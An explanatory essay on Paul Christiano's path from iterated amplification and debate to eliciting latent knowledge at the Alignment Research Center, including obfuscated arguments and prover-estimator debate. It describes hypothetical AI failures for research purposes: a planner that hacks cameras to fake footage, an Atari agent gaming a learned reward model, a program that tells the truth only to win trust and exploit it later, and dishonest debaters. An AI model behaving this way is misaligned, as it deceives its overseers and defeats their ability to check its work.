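# The turn from amplification to eliciting latent knowledge at the Alignment Research Center

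## Iterated amplification and the problem it was meant to solve

Iterated amplification is a method Paul Christiano proposed for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to build systems that try to do what their users want. In iterated amplification, developers train a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of the current model, then repeat the process with the improved model. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and that December ARC named a different problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), as central. ELK means training a model to report what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot observe. The argument that leads from amplification to ELK begins with a simple picture of how a capable AI system could go wrong.

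A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The training loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Generalization is how the trained model behaves on inputs outside the training examples. The loss can only penalise mistakes that a person or program can score, so whether the model avoids other mistakes depends on how it generalizes.

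### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano reasons from a concrete training method that a developer might well use and that he expects to end badly if the models are powerful enough. He calls it the unaligned benchmark because a safe method has to compete with it. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) gives a short version, in which an AI system observes the world through cameras and controls some motors. Its developers train a model on the recordings to forecast what the cameras would show for any sequence of actions. They ask people to rate samples of this forecast footage and train a second model to predict the ratings, since nobody could watch every candidate. In use, a planner searches for actions whose forecast footage the second model predicts people would rate highly, and the system carries them out.

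This works tolerably as long as the raters' picture of events is at least as good as the predictive model's, because a future that looks good on video will then mostly be good. Problems arise once the model's picture is better than theirs. Some plans then gain influence in ways that the model represents well but a person watching the footage would never notice. Christiano's example is a plan that changes some configuration files, opening a security hole nobody recognises, and sends an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker later takes over the cameras and can make the footage show anything.

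The planner can choose such a plan without malice. Far fewer things limit what a captured camera can transmit than limit how good the world can become by next year, so the best-looking footage is likely to be fake, and a search for high ratings will tend to find it. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a terrible future with a nice little village set up in front of the camera.

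A similar failure has occurred on a smaller scale in video games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which researchers trained a model of human ratings, froze it, and then trained a new player to maximise the predicted ratings. The predicted ratings rose while the actual game score collapsed. New ratings can correct the model in Atari, because a person can see that the player is doing badly. In the camera case, the raters have themselves been fooled, so more ratings from them would only confirm the mistake.

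Christiano thinks this is fairly likely to happen eventually, though it is far from certain and may be a long way off. His argument does not require more certainty than that, because he rejects a training method as soon as he can tell one plausible story of how it fails. The general problem of judging systems more capable than their judges is called scalable oversight. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, held that the models of its day had not yet reached that point, because a person could still follow what they did even when their transcripts were long.

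An alternative to training on ratings is to train the model to copy what a skilled person would do. This is safer because the model stays within the range of human behaviour, but it also keeps the model from getting much better than the person. Christiano designed amplification to avoid this trade-off.

### One round of amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transit system. A model trained on people's snap judgments would inherit their faults. A model trained on how transit systems actually turn out would have to wait ten years for each new data point. A round of amplification goes like this:

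1. A person receives the question and splits it into parts. Which design is more useful? Which costs less? What could go wrong with each?
2. Copies of the current model answer the parts, each copy working on its own.
3. The person reads the answers and combines them into a verdict. Value judgments come in here, for instance about which risks are acceptable.
4. The developers train the model to produce, from the original question alone, the verdict that the person and the copies reached together.

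The newly trained model becomes the helper in the next round. At first the model's answers are noise, so the person is effectively working alone. The model learns to answer the easy questions that the person can answer unaided. With its help the person can then answer slightly harder questions, the model learns to answer these too, and so on. The division of labour need not be efficient. If a person working with ten copies of the model does even a little better than one copy, the model can learn from their answers.

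Christiano took encouragement from AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes how the program picks each move by a slow search of 1,600 steps, guided by a fast network that is trained to predict what the search will choose. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network a better target. Go's final score provides an outside check on this process, whereas the only standard in amplification is how the person divides questions and weighs the answers.

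Iterated amplification is meant to save human work. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research non-profit that studied how to divide up thinking, describes a worker who has fifteen minutes per task and can pass sub-tasks to other workers under the same limit. If each worker asks ten sub-questions, down to three levels below the original question, the answer takes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 consultations, or about 278 hours of human thought. That is roughly seven working weeks, and no developer could pay for it across thousands of training examples.

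With amplification nobody has to. In each round a person spends fifteen minutes on a question and the copies supply the rest. If the imitation were perfect, the model's answers would stand for the following amounts of human work:

| After round | Consultations per answer | Equivalent human time | Time a person actually spends per training question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
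| 2 | 11 | 2 hours 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 111 | 27 hours 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 1,111 | 277 hours 45 minutes | 15 minutes |

A fifth round would bring the figure to nearly 2,800 hours. Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that, with unlimited data, model size and training time, the model would come to reproduce an endless tree of people consulting people. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

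The argument for safety is inductive. The first model copies a well-meaning person. A well-meaning person with safe helpers makes a safe team, the second model copies that team, and each later model inherits its predecessor's good behaviour. Each step assumes that the copying is faithful and that small errors do not accumulate. The second assumption is demanding. If each consultation independently had a one in a thousand chance of going badly enough to spoil the final answer, a tree of 1,111 consultations would avoid such a failure only about a third of the time. Ought concluded that reliability has to grow along with capability. Leike and colleagues also considered it an open question whether errors grow or die out from round to round.

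Applying amplification to the benchmark changes the overseer, meaning whoever judges a model's outputs during training. The overseer becomes a person with assistants, rather than a person alone with a video. The assistants can read the configuration files, ask what the email is for, and point out consequences the person missed. They become more capable as the planner does.

Christiano and colleagues first tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, with a short hand-written program standing in for the person. In one puzzle, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and must find where item *x* ends up after *k* shuffles. For 16 shuffles, the program splits the question in two: where *x* is after 8 shuffles, and where an item starting from that place would be after another 8. The program could look up the result of a single shuffle, but the model never received the correct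 answers to the longer questions. It learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Training consulted the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas direct training used tens of millions of worked examples. The puzzles were built to split neatly into smaller questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split up interesting questions about the real world.

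### Debate and recursive reward modeling

Two other proposals from 2018 also aim to break a hard judgment into pieces a person can handle. In the first, described in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Asked where to go on holiday, for example, one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider every argument about every destination, because each system attacks the weakest points in the other's case. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. They came up with debate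 while trying to understand amplification better.

Recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, still trains an agent to score well on a learned model of human ratings, but it gives the raters help. Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the user rates the book using these reports. Each of those jobs is simpler than writing a novel, so the user can train the helpers first, by the same method. Leike and colleagues describe the result as a form of iterated amplification in which ratings replace imitation.

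### Why a safe method has to be competitive

Christiano requires a method to be both safe and competitive. A competitive method needs only slightly more computation than the unaligned benchmark and performs about as well. He rules out a method if there is a plausible story in which it needs far more computation, performs much worse, or becomes dangerous.

Christiano's reason is competitive pressure. If the safe system costs ten times as much to train, or makes noticeably worse plans, any company or army that chooses the unsafe one gets ahead of those that hold back, and the wider the gap, the harder it becomes for the others to keep holding back. Christiano told Filan that if AI turns out to be by far the most efficient way to get things done, people with misgivings about it will have no good way to opt out, and coordinating them all to hold back may be very hard.

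Hubinger divides the requirement in two. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He adds that a proposal to build nothing would be perfectly safe but would not change the danger from everyone else's systems.

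Christiano's requirement may be too strict. Irving and colleagues, including Christiano, allow that if safe methods produce weaker systems, society could wait for the safe methods to catch up and still get most of the benefit, provided the delay is acceptable. How strict the requirement should be therefore depends on a political judgment about whether the leading developers could agree to wait. Christiano prefers a method that would work even if they could not.

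Amplification is efficient to run because the finished product is a single model that answers in one go, without a tree of helpers. Its training efficiency is less certain, since a doubling of training demands on toy puzzles is weak evidence about a system that has to learn from real people. Its performance is the most doubtful. Hubinger notes that if some problems can be solved only by flashes of intuition that a tree of people cannot reproduce, amplification will lose to methods that can reproduce them. To stay competitive, an overseer also cannot ignore a forecast from the predictive model just because they cannot check it, since the unaligned benchmark will use that forecast and plan better for it. The overseer therefore needs some way of finding out what the model knows, and Christiano came to doubt that amplification could always provide one.

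## Knowledge that amplification cannot pass on

An overseer can be smarter than the AI system it trains and still miss something the system knows. Suppose developers train a system to write original stories, and it copies a passage from an obscure book. The overseer would have to search every book to notice, so it rewards the story for reading well, and training makes copying more likely. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer must judge an action without information that the system had when choosing it.

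In March 2016 Jessica Taylor restated the *informed oversight* problem in terms of two agents. Agent A takes an action, and agent B estimates how good it is. If B could also see A's thought processes, B could use everything A knew. But B would then have to understand something about how A's mind is built, and Taylor hoped for a solution that assumed little about that. The same year, Taylor et al. (2016) listed informed oversight among eight machine learning research topics that they thought tractable at the time.

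Amplification depends on the overseer knowing whatever the system knows, because the training signal comes from the overseer. The overseer rewards each action with its best estimate of how good that action really is, so a system that seeks reward picks one action over another only if the overseer expects it to be better. If the overseer has all of the system's information, the developers trust its estimate above the system's, so they should also expect the chosen action to be better. The argument fails if the overseer lacks some of that information, because the developers then have no reason to trust its estimate.

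The argument also assumes that the system keeps choosing the best-rewarded action in situations that did not occur in training, which is a separate problem. However, the overseer needs to know only the facts that the system's choices depend on, not everything that happens inside the system.

### What it takes to know what a model knows

It is not obvious what it means for a trained model, which only does arithmetic, to know a fact. Christiano proposed a definition in January 2019, in *Towards formalizing universality*. He allows any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to a computation, as long as the method does not do the hard computation itself. For example, if one assumes that a chess program is trying to win, one can infer from its moves that it expects Black to come out ahead in a certain line. If a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 had the number been composite,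 one can conclude that it knows the number is prime. The overseer's beliefs are easier to find because one can ask the overseer.

Christiano then needs to say when an overseer is better informed than a computation. He cannot require it to be more accurate on every question, since even someone who learns a true fact will shift the wrong way on a few others. He uses a test of trust instead. Write E for the expectations of the person deciding whether to rely on the overseer, E₁ for the overseer's expectations and E₂ for the computation's. The overseer dominates the computation if, for every quantity X and almost any information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

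E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

Suppose the person wants to know whether a new computer design has a hidden backdoor. They learn that the overseer puts the chance at 70%, while the beliefs inside the model that drew up the design imply 10%. If the overseer dominates the model, the person should settle on about 70%. If they would move towards 10%, they must think the model's beliefs reflect something the overseer missed.

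An overseer is "ascription universal", in Christiano's term, if it dominates every computation it might have to oversee. No fixed overseer could do this, because there is always a larger computation. He therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation, which may be an entire training run, and requires it to be only slightly more powerful than that computation. The result depends on who applies the test, which Christiano acknowledged is a weakness. An overseer who lacks a fact that you know cannot be universal from your point of view.

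The difficulty of passing the test depends on where the computation's beliefs come from. Christiano considered programs found by searching for whatever best predicts some past data. One such program might reason by explicit deduction, starting from premises such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". A team of people can follow the deductions, see that they fit the data and come to accept the premises. Another program might simulate a room with Alice and Bob in it, atom by atom. The simulation contains a lot of information about Alice and Bob, but only as positions of atoms, so the team must also work out how those positions correspond to facts about people. Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the physics.

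Christiano also described a stranger program, which forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers to satisfy certain constraints and then reading the forecast from one corner. The other entries may correspond to facts about the world, but they are unlabeled. A team can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but working out what the rest of the table means and whether to believe it is much harder. There may be a mathematical reason why such tables are accurate, but it could be harder to find than the program was, and he did not expect every successful method to have one. He was fairly hopeful about overseeing systems that design other systems, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work". He listed several practical versions of amplification and debate, and thought none of them was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

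### Inaccessible information

In June 2020 Christiano returned to these hard cases and called the missing knowledge inaccessible information. A fact is accessible if people can check it at least once during training, using other accessible facts, or if it comes by transfer, which means that the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right also gets this one right. Facts that meet neither condition are inaccessible. As an example of transfer, a model that predicts the next minute, hour and day may also predict next year correctly if it has learned a physical simulation that can run for longer. Christiano considered this kind of transfer dicey and did not know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

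Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what Alice will say. Anyone can compare its predictions with her words. To predict well, the model probably builds a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, because her thoughts explain her words. But nobody can check a claim about her thoughts, and predicting her speech doesn't require describing them in readable form. The model would need extra machinery to turn its internal picture into sentences. Training it to say something plausible about her thoughts may only teach it to say what its trainers would believe. Christiano gives many similar examples. People can read a bank statement but may not be able to find out how much money someone really has, and they can see what is on a computer screen without knowing whether someone has broken into the computer.

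Transfer makes a fact accessible only if the model's answer is right. Developers who cannot check the answer cannot tell whether transfer has worked, so they could have a correct answer and no reason to believe it.

Scientific theories also earn trust mainly through successful predictions, but Christiano is not much worried about them because they are usually very simple. He is more worried about knowledge that resembles intuition. An experienced programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, but have little evidence except that their past hunches have mostly been right. A large trained model might consist mostly of similar hunches.

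Christiano gives three conditions under which inaccessible information becomes dangerous. One is that people care about the inaccessible facts. They clearly do, since they want things to actually be going well, not just to look that way on camera.

Another is that a system that can use inaccessible facts has an advantage over one that cannot. Christiano asks the reader to imagine a company that decides everything by A/B tests, trying two versions and keeping the one that scores better on an easily checked measure. The company would use up whatever it did not measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, its customers would lose patience, and it would soon be in trouble with regulators. Christiano fears that people who can ask their AI systems only about accessible facts would lose to their competitors in the same way.

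The remaining condition is that some AI systems use inaccessible facts to pursue long-term goals that conflict with human interests. A system trained to maximise reward over the next 50 minutes might generalise to maximising it over the next 50 years. People can aim AI systems at human flourishing only if that particular quantity is accessible, but any accessible long-term goal is enough to create danger if gaining influence would serve it.

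Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the argument in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, was not sure that inaccessibility was the main source of the danger. He often thinks of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a very long time, which assumes that human reasoning stays reliable far beyond the point where anyone has tested it. AI reasoning may well stay reliable too. If so, an AI system could reliably work out inaccessible facts, and the main danger would be that it used them for the wrong goal.

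Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own. At some point there would be useful knowledge that amplification never produces, and a model that learns by copying the amplified overseer would never acquire it. He still thought amplification was the best concrete strategy available, and he knew of no other approach that made progress on this difficulty.

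### Where the tree of questions runs out

*My research methodology* and Christiano's replies to readers there explain most clearly why amplification never produces this knowledge. The problem arises when a system learns from a huge dataset, as in translation. Suppose that people who read only English have to translate from another language, using a million sentences paired with English versions. An ordinary model would learn the language by gradient descent on these pairs, but amplification has to get the same knowledge from people who split up questions.

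The person at the top might ask one helper what the first half of the collection implies about a puzzling word, and ask another what the second half implies. Each helper splits their share in half again. After 20 rounds of halving, each helper at the bottom has about one sentence, and the tree contains roughly two million consultations. All of them concern a single word, and nobody can settle its meaning without also learning the grammar and much of the vocabulary around it.

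For the algorithmic puzzles of 2018, amplification avoided enormous trees by training the model to answer each sub-question in one step. That does not work here, because the model would need to have available what the first half of the collection implies, what the second half implies, and so on down the tree. Christiano argues that these intermediate results are too large for the model to memorise, and that working them out again would take too much computation, since it would repeat much of the original learning for every question. Gradient descent avoids both problems because it uses each intermediate state once, overwrites it and keeps only the final parameters.

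The predictive model in Christiano's camera example has the same kind of history. It learns from a lot of video and comes to represent events that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a computer. Christiano assumes that these predictions are economically useful and have no close substitute. Assistants can help the overseer examine any written argument, but the reason to believe the prediction about the code lies in the whole course of training, which seems impossible to divide among assistants. The overseer cannot ignore the prediction and stay competitive, but relying on it may mean approving a plan in which the unseen code takes over the cameras.

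Asking how often the model has been right in the past would help only a little. A team can divide up that question, and a good record is a reason to trust the model's forecasts of camera footage, but it is a much weaker reason to trust the model on matters that were never tested. A program that told the truth only to gain people's trust and exploit it later would also have an excellent record. To guard against that, the overseer would have to know what was going on inside the program.

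Christiano responded by looking for a different model of the data, one that people could understand and use to make equally good predictions. He called this approach imitative generalization.

### When Christiano began to doubt amplification

In 2021 Shah asked Christiano what had changed his mind, since people had been raising translation and flashes of insight as hard cases for years. Christiano remembered first discussing the translation example at a workshop, which he thought was in 2016. At that time he believed the learning itself might take place inside the tree of people, and the big open question seemed to be whether the system would stay aligned while it learned.

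Until mid-2017, Christiano thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. He guessed that his optimism peaked while he was writing a post about ALBA, an early version of the method, and that by the time he finished it he could already describe how the method might fail. By early 2018 he had concluded that it needed additional fundamental ingredients. He discussed them with colleagues at OpenAI, mainly Geoffrey Irving, who he believes was never as worried. Christiano attributed this partly to the fact that he was looking for a method that would hold in the worst case, while Irving wanted one that worked well enough in practice.

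Christiano gave two reasons why his views had not changed faster. He moved into more applied work in 2016. He also had only a vague idea of what informed oversight required, and needed to work through many examples before he felt confident about which parts were hard.

This is a recollection from some years later, but it agrees with what he wrote at the time. The universality post of January 2019 already includes the hard cases. In 2020 Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on Christiano's work, asked whether the essay on inaccessible information meant that he had become more pessimistic. Christiano said it did not, and explained that he was trying to identify the hard cases for amplification, which he suspected would be hard for other strategies too. The essay therefore made public a doubt he had held for about two years. He still did not consider the matter settled in 2021, when he wrote that it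 was not "super obvious" that amplification could not work, and that nobody had yet written up very clean arguments against it.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Amplification and debate have a further problem, which arises even when a question needs no learning from data. Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano found it while testing debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. *Debate update* (2020) describes several dishonest tactics and the rules they introduced to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. To prevent this, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate has gone since.

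A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a few false steps without knowing which steps are false. The researchers who named these "obfuscated arguments" had no fix for them. To build one, the debater starts with an answer that may be wrong and finds a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater asserts that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument will probably contain enough false claims to make a false answer easy to defend.

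Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. In a slightly tidied version of their example, the dishonest debater says that the number is prime. If it were not, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root. So the debater picks some number X and makes two claims: no prime factor lies below X, and none lies between X and the square root. Exactly one of these is false. The honest debater can prove by a standard test that RSA-2048 is not prime, but cannot say which claim is false. Anyone who could do that for every X could find the smaller factor by halving the search range about a thousand times.

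The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest one, saying that the proof behind the standard test must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's contains an error but cannot locate it. Checking steps at random does not help much, because if an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, the judge must check 500 of them to have an even chance of finding it.

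Barnes and Christiano did not think debate would really fail on RSA-2048, since an honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than checking the test. They were more concerned about the physics questions, where they could not tell dishonest arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long. They wrote out two of them less than halfway, and each already had about 30 steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

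The earlier theory of debate did not face this problem because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw. Under that assumption, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. This shrinks the class to MA, roughly the problems whose answers come with a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

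That is a severe limit, because models and people may need very different amounts of space to set out the same reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be quite short in a form an AI system can judge but infeasibly long in a form a person can judge. Experts have a similar problem when they explain their reasoning to laypeople. Their concepts allow a compact argument, but they often trust those concepts because of long experience, which they cannot set out as a series of steps.

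Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge reached by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge learned from data. Debate was meant for the first kind, and they now doubted that it could handle even that when the arguments were large. They thought developers could make progress either by finding a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably spot flaws, or by finding some way to trust what models learn from data without verifying it case by case. They described their ultimate goal as a mechanism for learning anything that a model knows, which is close to the problem ARC announced a year later.

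### A debate that uses probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the first of these ways forward. They change the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. One system, the prover, answers a question and splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The other system, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
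3. The prover picks one of these claims and says that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Under these rules, the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw. In the RSA-2048 example, the dishonest prover picks X and makes its two claims. If the factor seems equally likely to lie on either side of X, the estimator gives each claim a probability of 50%. The dishonest prover then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, but it doesn't know where the factor is either.

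Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. They construct the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so the prover's strategy has to be fixed first. The second is that an honest prover can always win if it can split its claim into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not greatly affect the truth of the whole.

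Many correct arguments are unstable. If a proof has 1,000 necessary steps, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the conclusion has a probability of only about 37%. The prover cannot easily object, since 99.9% is close to the truth. Good test coverage for a program is more robust, because many tests together can show that the code works even if no single test is conclusive. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, because it cannot tell which are correct. Barnes and Christiano describe it as preserving arguments that are robust to a few errors, but not long, delicate ones.

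The definition of stability had to be revised because an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which three of the co-authors found and fixed. The corrected version, dated July 2026, measures changes in the probability of each part by itself, whereas the original used the probability of one part given others. The theorems describe how ideal players would behave in a game, and experiments are needed to determine whether training would lead real models to play this way.

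Debate's guarantees would not cover the knowledge that models absorb from data. They apply to yes-or-no questions where the correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that someone could check step by step with the help of human judgement. Debate might work well for claims about a model's track record, since the claim that it predicted 99% of a set of video frames correctly can be correct despite small mistakes about individual frames. A claim about unseen code on a computer is harder, because the prover would have to defend it by saying that some pattern inside the model represents a security breach, and a human judge would have no way to tell whether this was true.

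## Why Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded ARC

Christiano worked at OpenAI from January 2017 to the end of January 2021. According to Filan, he was running its language model alignment team by the time he left. He started ARC that March and announced it on 27 April in *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021), describing it as a non-profit for research on intent alignment, his more specific name for alignment.

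At first Christiano was ARC's only researcher. Mark Xu had joined him by the end of the year, when *ARC is hiring!* advertised for one or two more researchers. Applicants did not need a research background. ARC mainly wanted people excited about inventing algorithms and finding counterexamples to them. Its stated aim was to develop alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the models worked inside.

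ARC's early funding was modest. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $265,000 in March 2022. The FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $1.25 million the same year. After the exchange collapsed that November, ARC decided that this money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Alignment Research Center's *Funding from FTX* (2022) announced that ARC would set the money aside to return, and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy recommended a further grant of $1.25 million over two years in November, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022).

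### His reasons for leaving

Christiano said in *AMA*, an online question session that began three days after the announcement, that he left largely because he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He had always expected to return to it and did not think OpenAI was the best place for it. He would probably have left sooner, but Geoffrey Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team.

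Christiano said it was not entirely a coincidence that other people left OpenAI at about the same time as he did, though he declined to speak for them. Many of the colleagues he used to talk to had gone, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain from talking to people outside. The departures had also unsettled OpenAI's safety work, and it seemed to him an unusually good time to change who managed his team, though he admitted that this might have been a rationalization.

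Christiano still believed in applied work when he left OpenAI. He had stayed as long as he did largely to help set up a team that would apply the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models. He thought that even if alignment turned out not to be very hard, developers might fail by doing a poor job under pressure, and that a practised team was the best protection against that. If alignment did need big new ideas, the same kind of team would have to test and adopt them. Jan Leike was leading the OpenAI team by then, and Christiano continued to recommend it to people who wanted to do this work.

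When Shah asked about his return to theory under *My research methodology*, Christiano replied that he had stopped doing theory to help get applied work going and was going back to it for a variety of reasons. He denied that the return was a verdict on amplification, writing that his story was "definitely not" that he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. The dates support him, since he had concluded by early 2018 that amplification needed fundamental additions but stayed at OpenAI for about three more years.

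Christiano's doubts about amplification did affect what he worked on after he left. Asked which work he was most proud of, he named a line of theory that began with his early posts, continued through amplification to a clear picture of its limits, and led to his then-current project. In the spring of 2021, before that project became ELK, his best idea for overcoming those limits was imitative generalization, though he did not expect it to be the final solution. He also acknowledged that a period of theory might make him less hopeful about theory, in which case ARC's first hires would work on something else. ARC first presented ELK as its central problem that December.

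In the spring, Christiano had a plan for how theory might make a difference. ARC would look for algorithms that AI companies could adopt straight away and that would also help with more capable systems later. It would publish them, help companies use them, and advise people who were pressing the companies to take alignment seriously. If the companies refused, those people would at least have a specific proposal to argue for.

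### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano wants to rule out what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they tend to learn and how they change as they get larger. Christiano would prefer a method that works however those facts turn out, so he looks for one that holds up in the worst case he can plausibly imagine. He goes about it like this:

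1. Propose a training method that might be both safe and competitive.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method leads to egregious misalignment or cannot keep up with the unaligned benchmark.
3. If there is such a story, change the method to deal with it, or find a new method.
4. If no story comes to mind, work out the method in more detail, which makes failures easier to find, and look again.
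5. Stop when the method is precise enough to program and still nobody can tell a story in which it fails. Then build it and see how it works in practice.

ARC's December report on ELK presents the procedure as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the model and a breaker describes a case where that training would fail. Christiano had been playing both parts himself. The builder first proposed training on human ratings, and the breaker answered with the case of the faked camera footage. When the builder then proposed amplification, the breaker described a model with knowledge that no tree of questions can reach.

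The builder next proposed imitative generalization, which searches only among models that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. A model does well if people find it plausible and can use it to predict, for example, the next pixel of a video. Christiano hoped that people could then use the same model to tell whether someone had hacked the camera.

In the breaker's story, the AI system describes the world entirely in terms of atoms. The computer that stores the training videos is also made of atoms, so the system can read the next pixel from its simulation of that computer. To predict the video, people need all the facts about the atoms, but not claims about which atoms make up a person or a burglar. Every extra claim makes a model less plausible overall, and these claims don't improve its predictions, so the search leaves them out. People end up with a model that predicts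 every pixel but that they can't use to check whether the camera shows what is really happening.

When Christiano examined this story, he found a contradiction. The simulation would have to include the computer running it, and no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. But a more realistic system would use broader concepts than atoms for some parts of the world, and those concepts could still be finer than human ones, or alien to people. The facts connecting those concepts to things people care about would still be missing in the same way. Christiano decided that this version of the story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

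One reader asked why people wouldn't notice that the model gave them no information about the things they cared about, and search again. Noticing would avert the disaster, but the method would still fail. New searches would keep favouring the same kind of model, and developers who refused to use such models would fall behind the benchmark, which also counts as a failure.

Another reader pointed out that programmers use a similar loop to generate software automatically. To get one program that works for every input, they keep a list of inputs that have caused trouble, find a program that handles everything on the list, look for a new input that breaks it, and add that input to the list. A computer can sometimes establish that no such input is left. In Christiano's game a person has to think of the failure, so the stories may run out only because the breaker lacks imagination. Christiano answers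 that the players should then try to explain why no failure story is possible. He does not expect this to produce a proof of safety. At most, he hopes for some convincing arguments and several years in which people have tried to find a failure without success.

If the builder runs out of ideas first, Christiano goes back over the failure stories in more detail, in case one of them contradicts something people know about the world. He may also add an assumption that rules some of them out, such as his strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with aligned AI systems can copy whatever an unaligned system does to gain influence. If the stories still hold up, he tries to combine them into a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible. He would count that as a win too, because it would show what any workable method has to assume.

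A commenter named Ofer suggested that every helper model might be either too weak to be useful or too capable for people to be sure it is safe. If so, any method that relies on helpers, as amplification does, will at some point train a dangerous model with nothing available to check it. Ofer compared this with evolution, which went from the first mammals to humans, apparently without producing any creature that was both capable enough and reliably harmless.

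### What counts as a plausible story

Christiano treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. Shah worried that this made the breaker's job too easy, because one story seems to fit every method. In that story, the designers overlook some situation, and the model learns a rule that works in every situation they considered. When the overlooked situation arises, the rule fails and something terrible happens.

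Christiano starts from that story too, but he asks what rule the model learned and why following it in this situation would lead the model to kill people. The rule also has to do well in training, so he checks whether some other rule would have done even better or been easier for gradient descent to find. If so, the model would probably have learned that rule instead, and the story fails. He can't keep adding detail until he has specified a billion parameters, so after a limited number of these questions he accepts whatever story is left.

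Shah did not think he and Christiano really disagreed, but he said he could not reproduce Christiano's judgments about when to stop, and so could not use the method himself. This is a serious limitation, because two careful researchers could apply the method to the same proposal and reach opposite verdicts, with no agreed way to decide between them.

Computer scientists who study worst cases can test a disputed example directly. One of them might ask how an algorithm copes with a network made up of two dense clusters with only two links between them. If a colleague doubts that this is a problem, they can write down every link and run the algorithm. A story about the world can't be tested this way because it has too many details to write down. Christiano acknowledged the difference but thought it was usually one of degree, since theorists rarely write out the whole network either. He also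 pointed to the early days of cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

### Why the worst case might be easier

Christiano thinks the worst case may be easier to work on, even though a method that has to survive every plausible story of how it could fail has to meet a much higher standard than one that only has to work on the models people actually train. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice, and the Alignment Research Center can rule out most algorithms without programming them. Researchers can use very simple or extreme examples, because the method is supposed to work there too. They also don't need to know what future AI systems will look like or how soon they will arrive.

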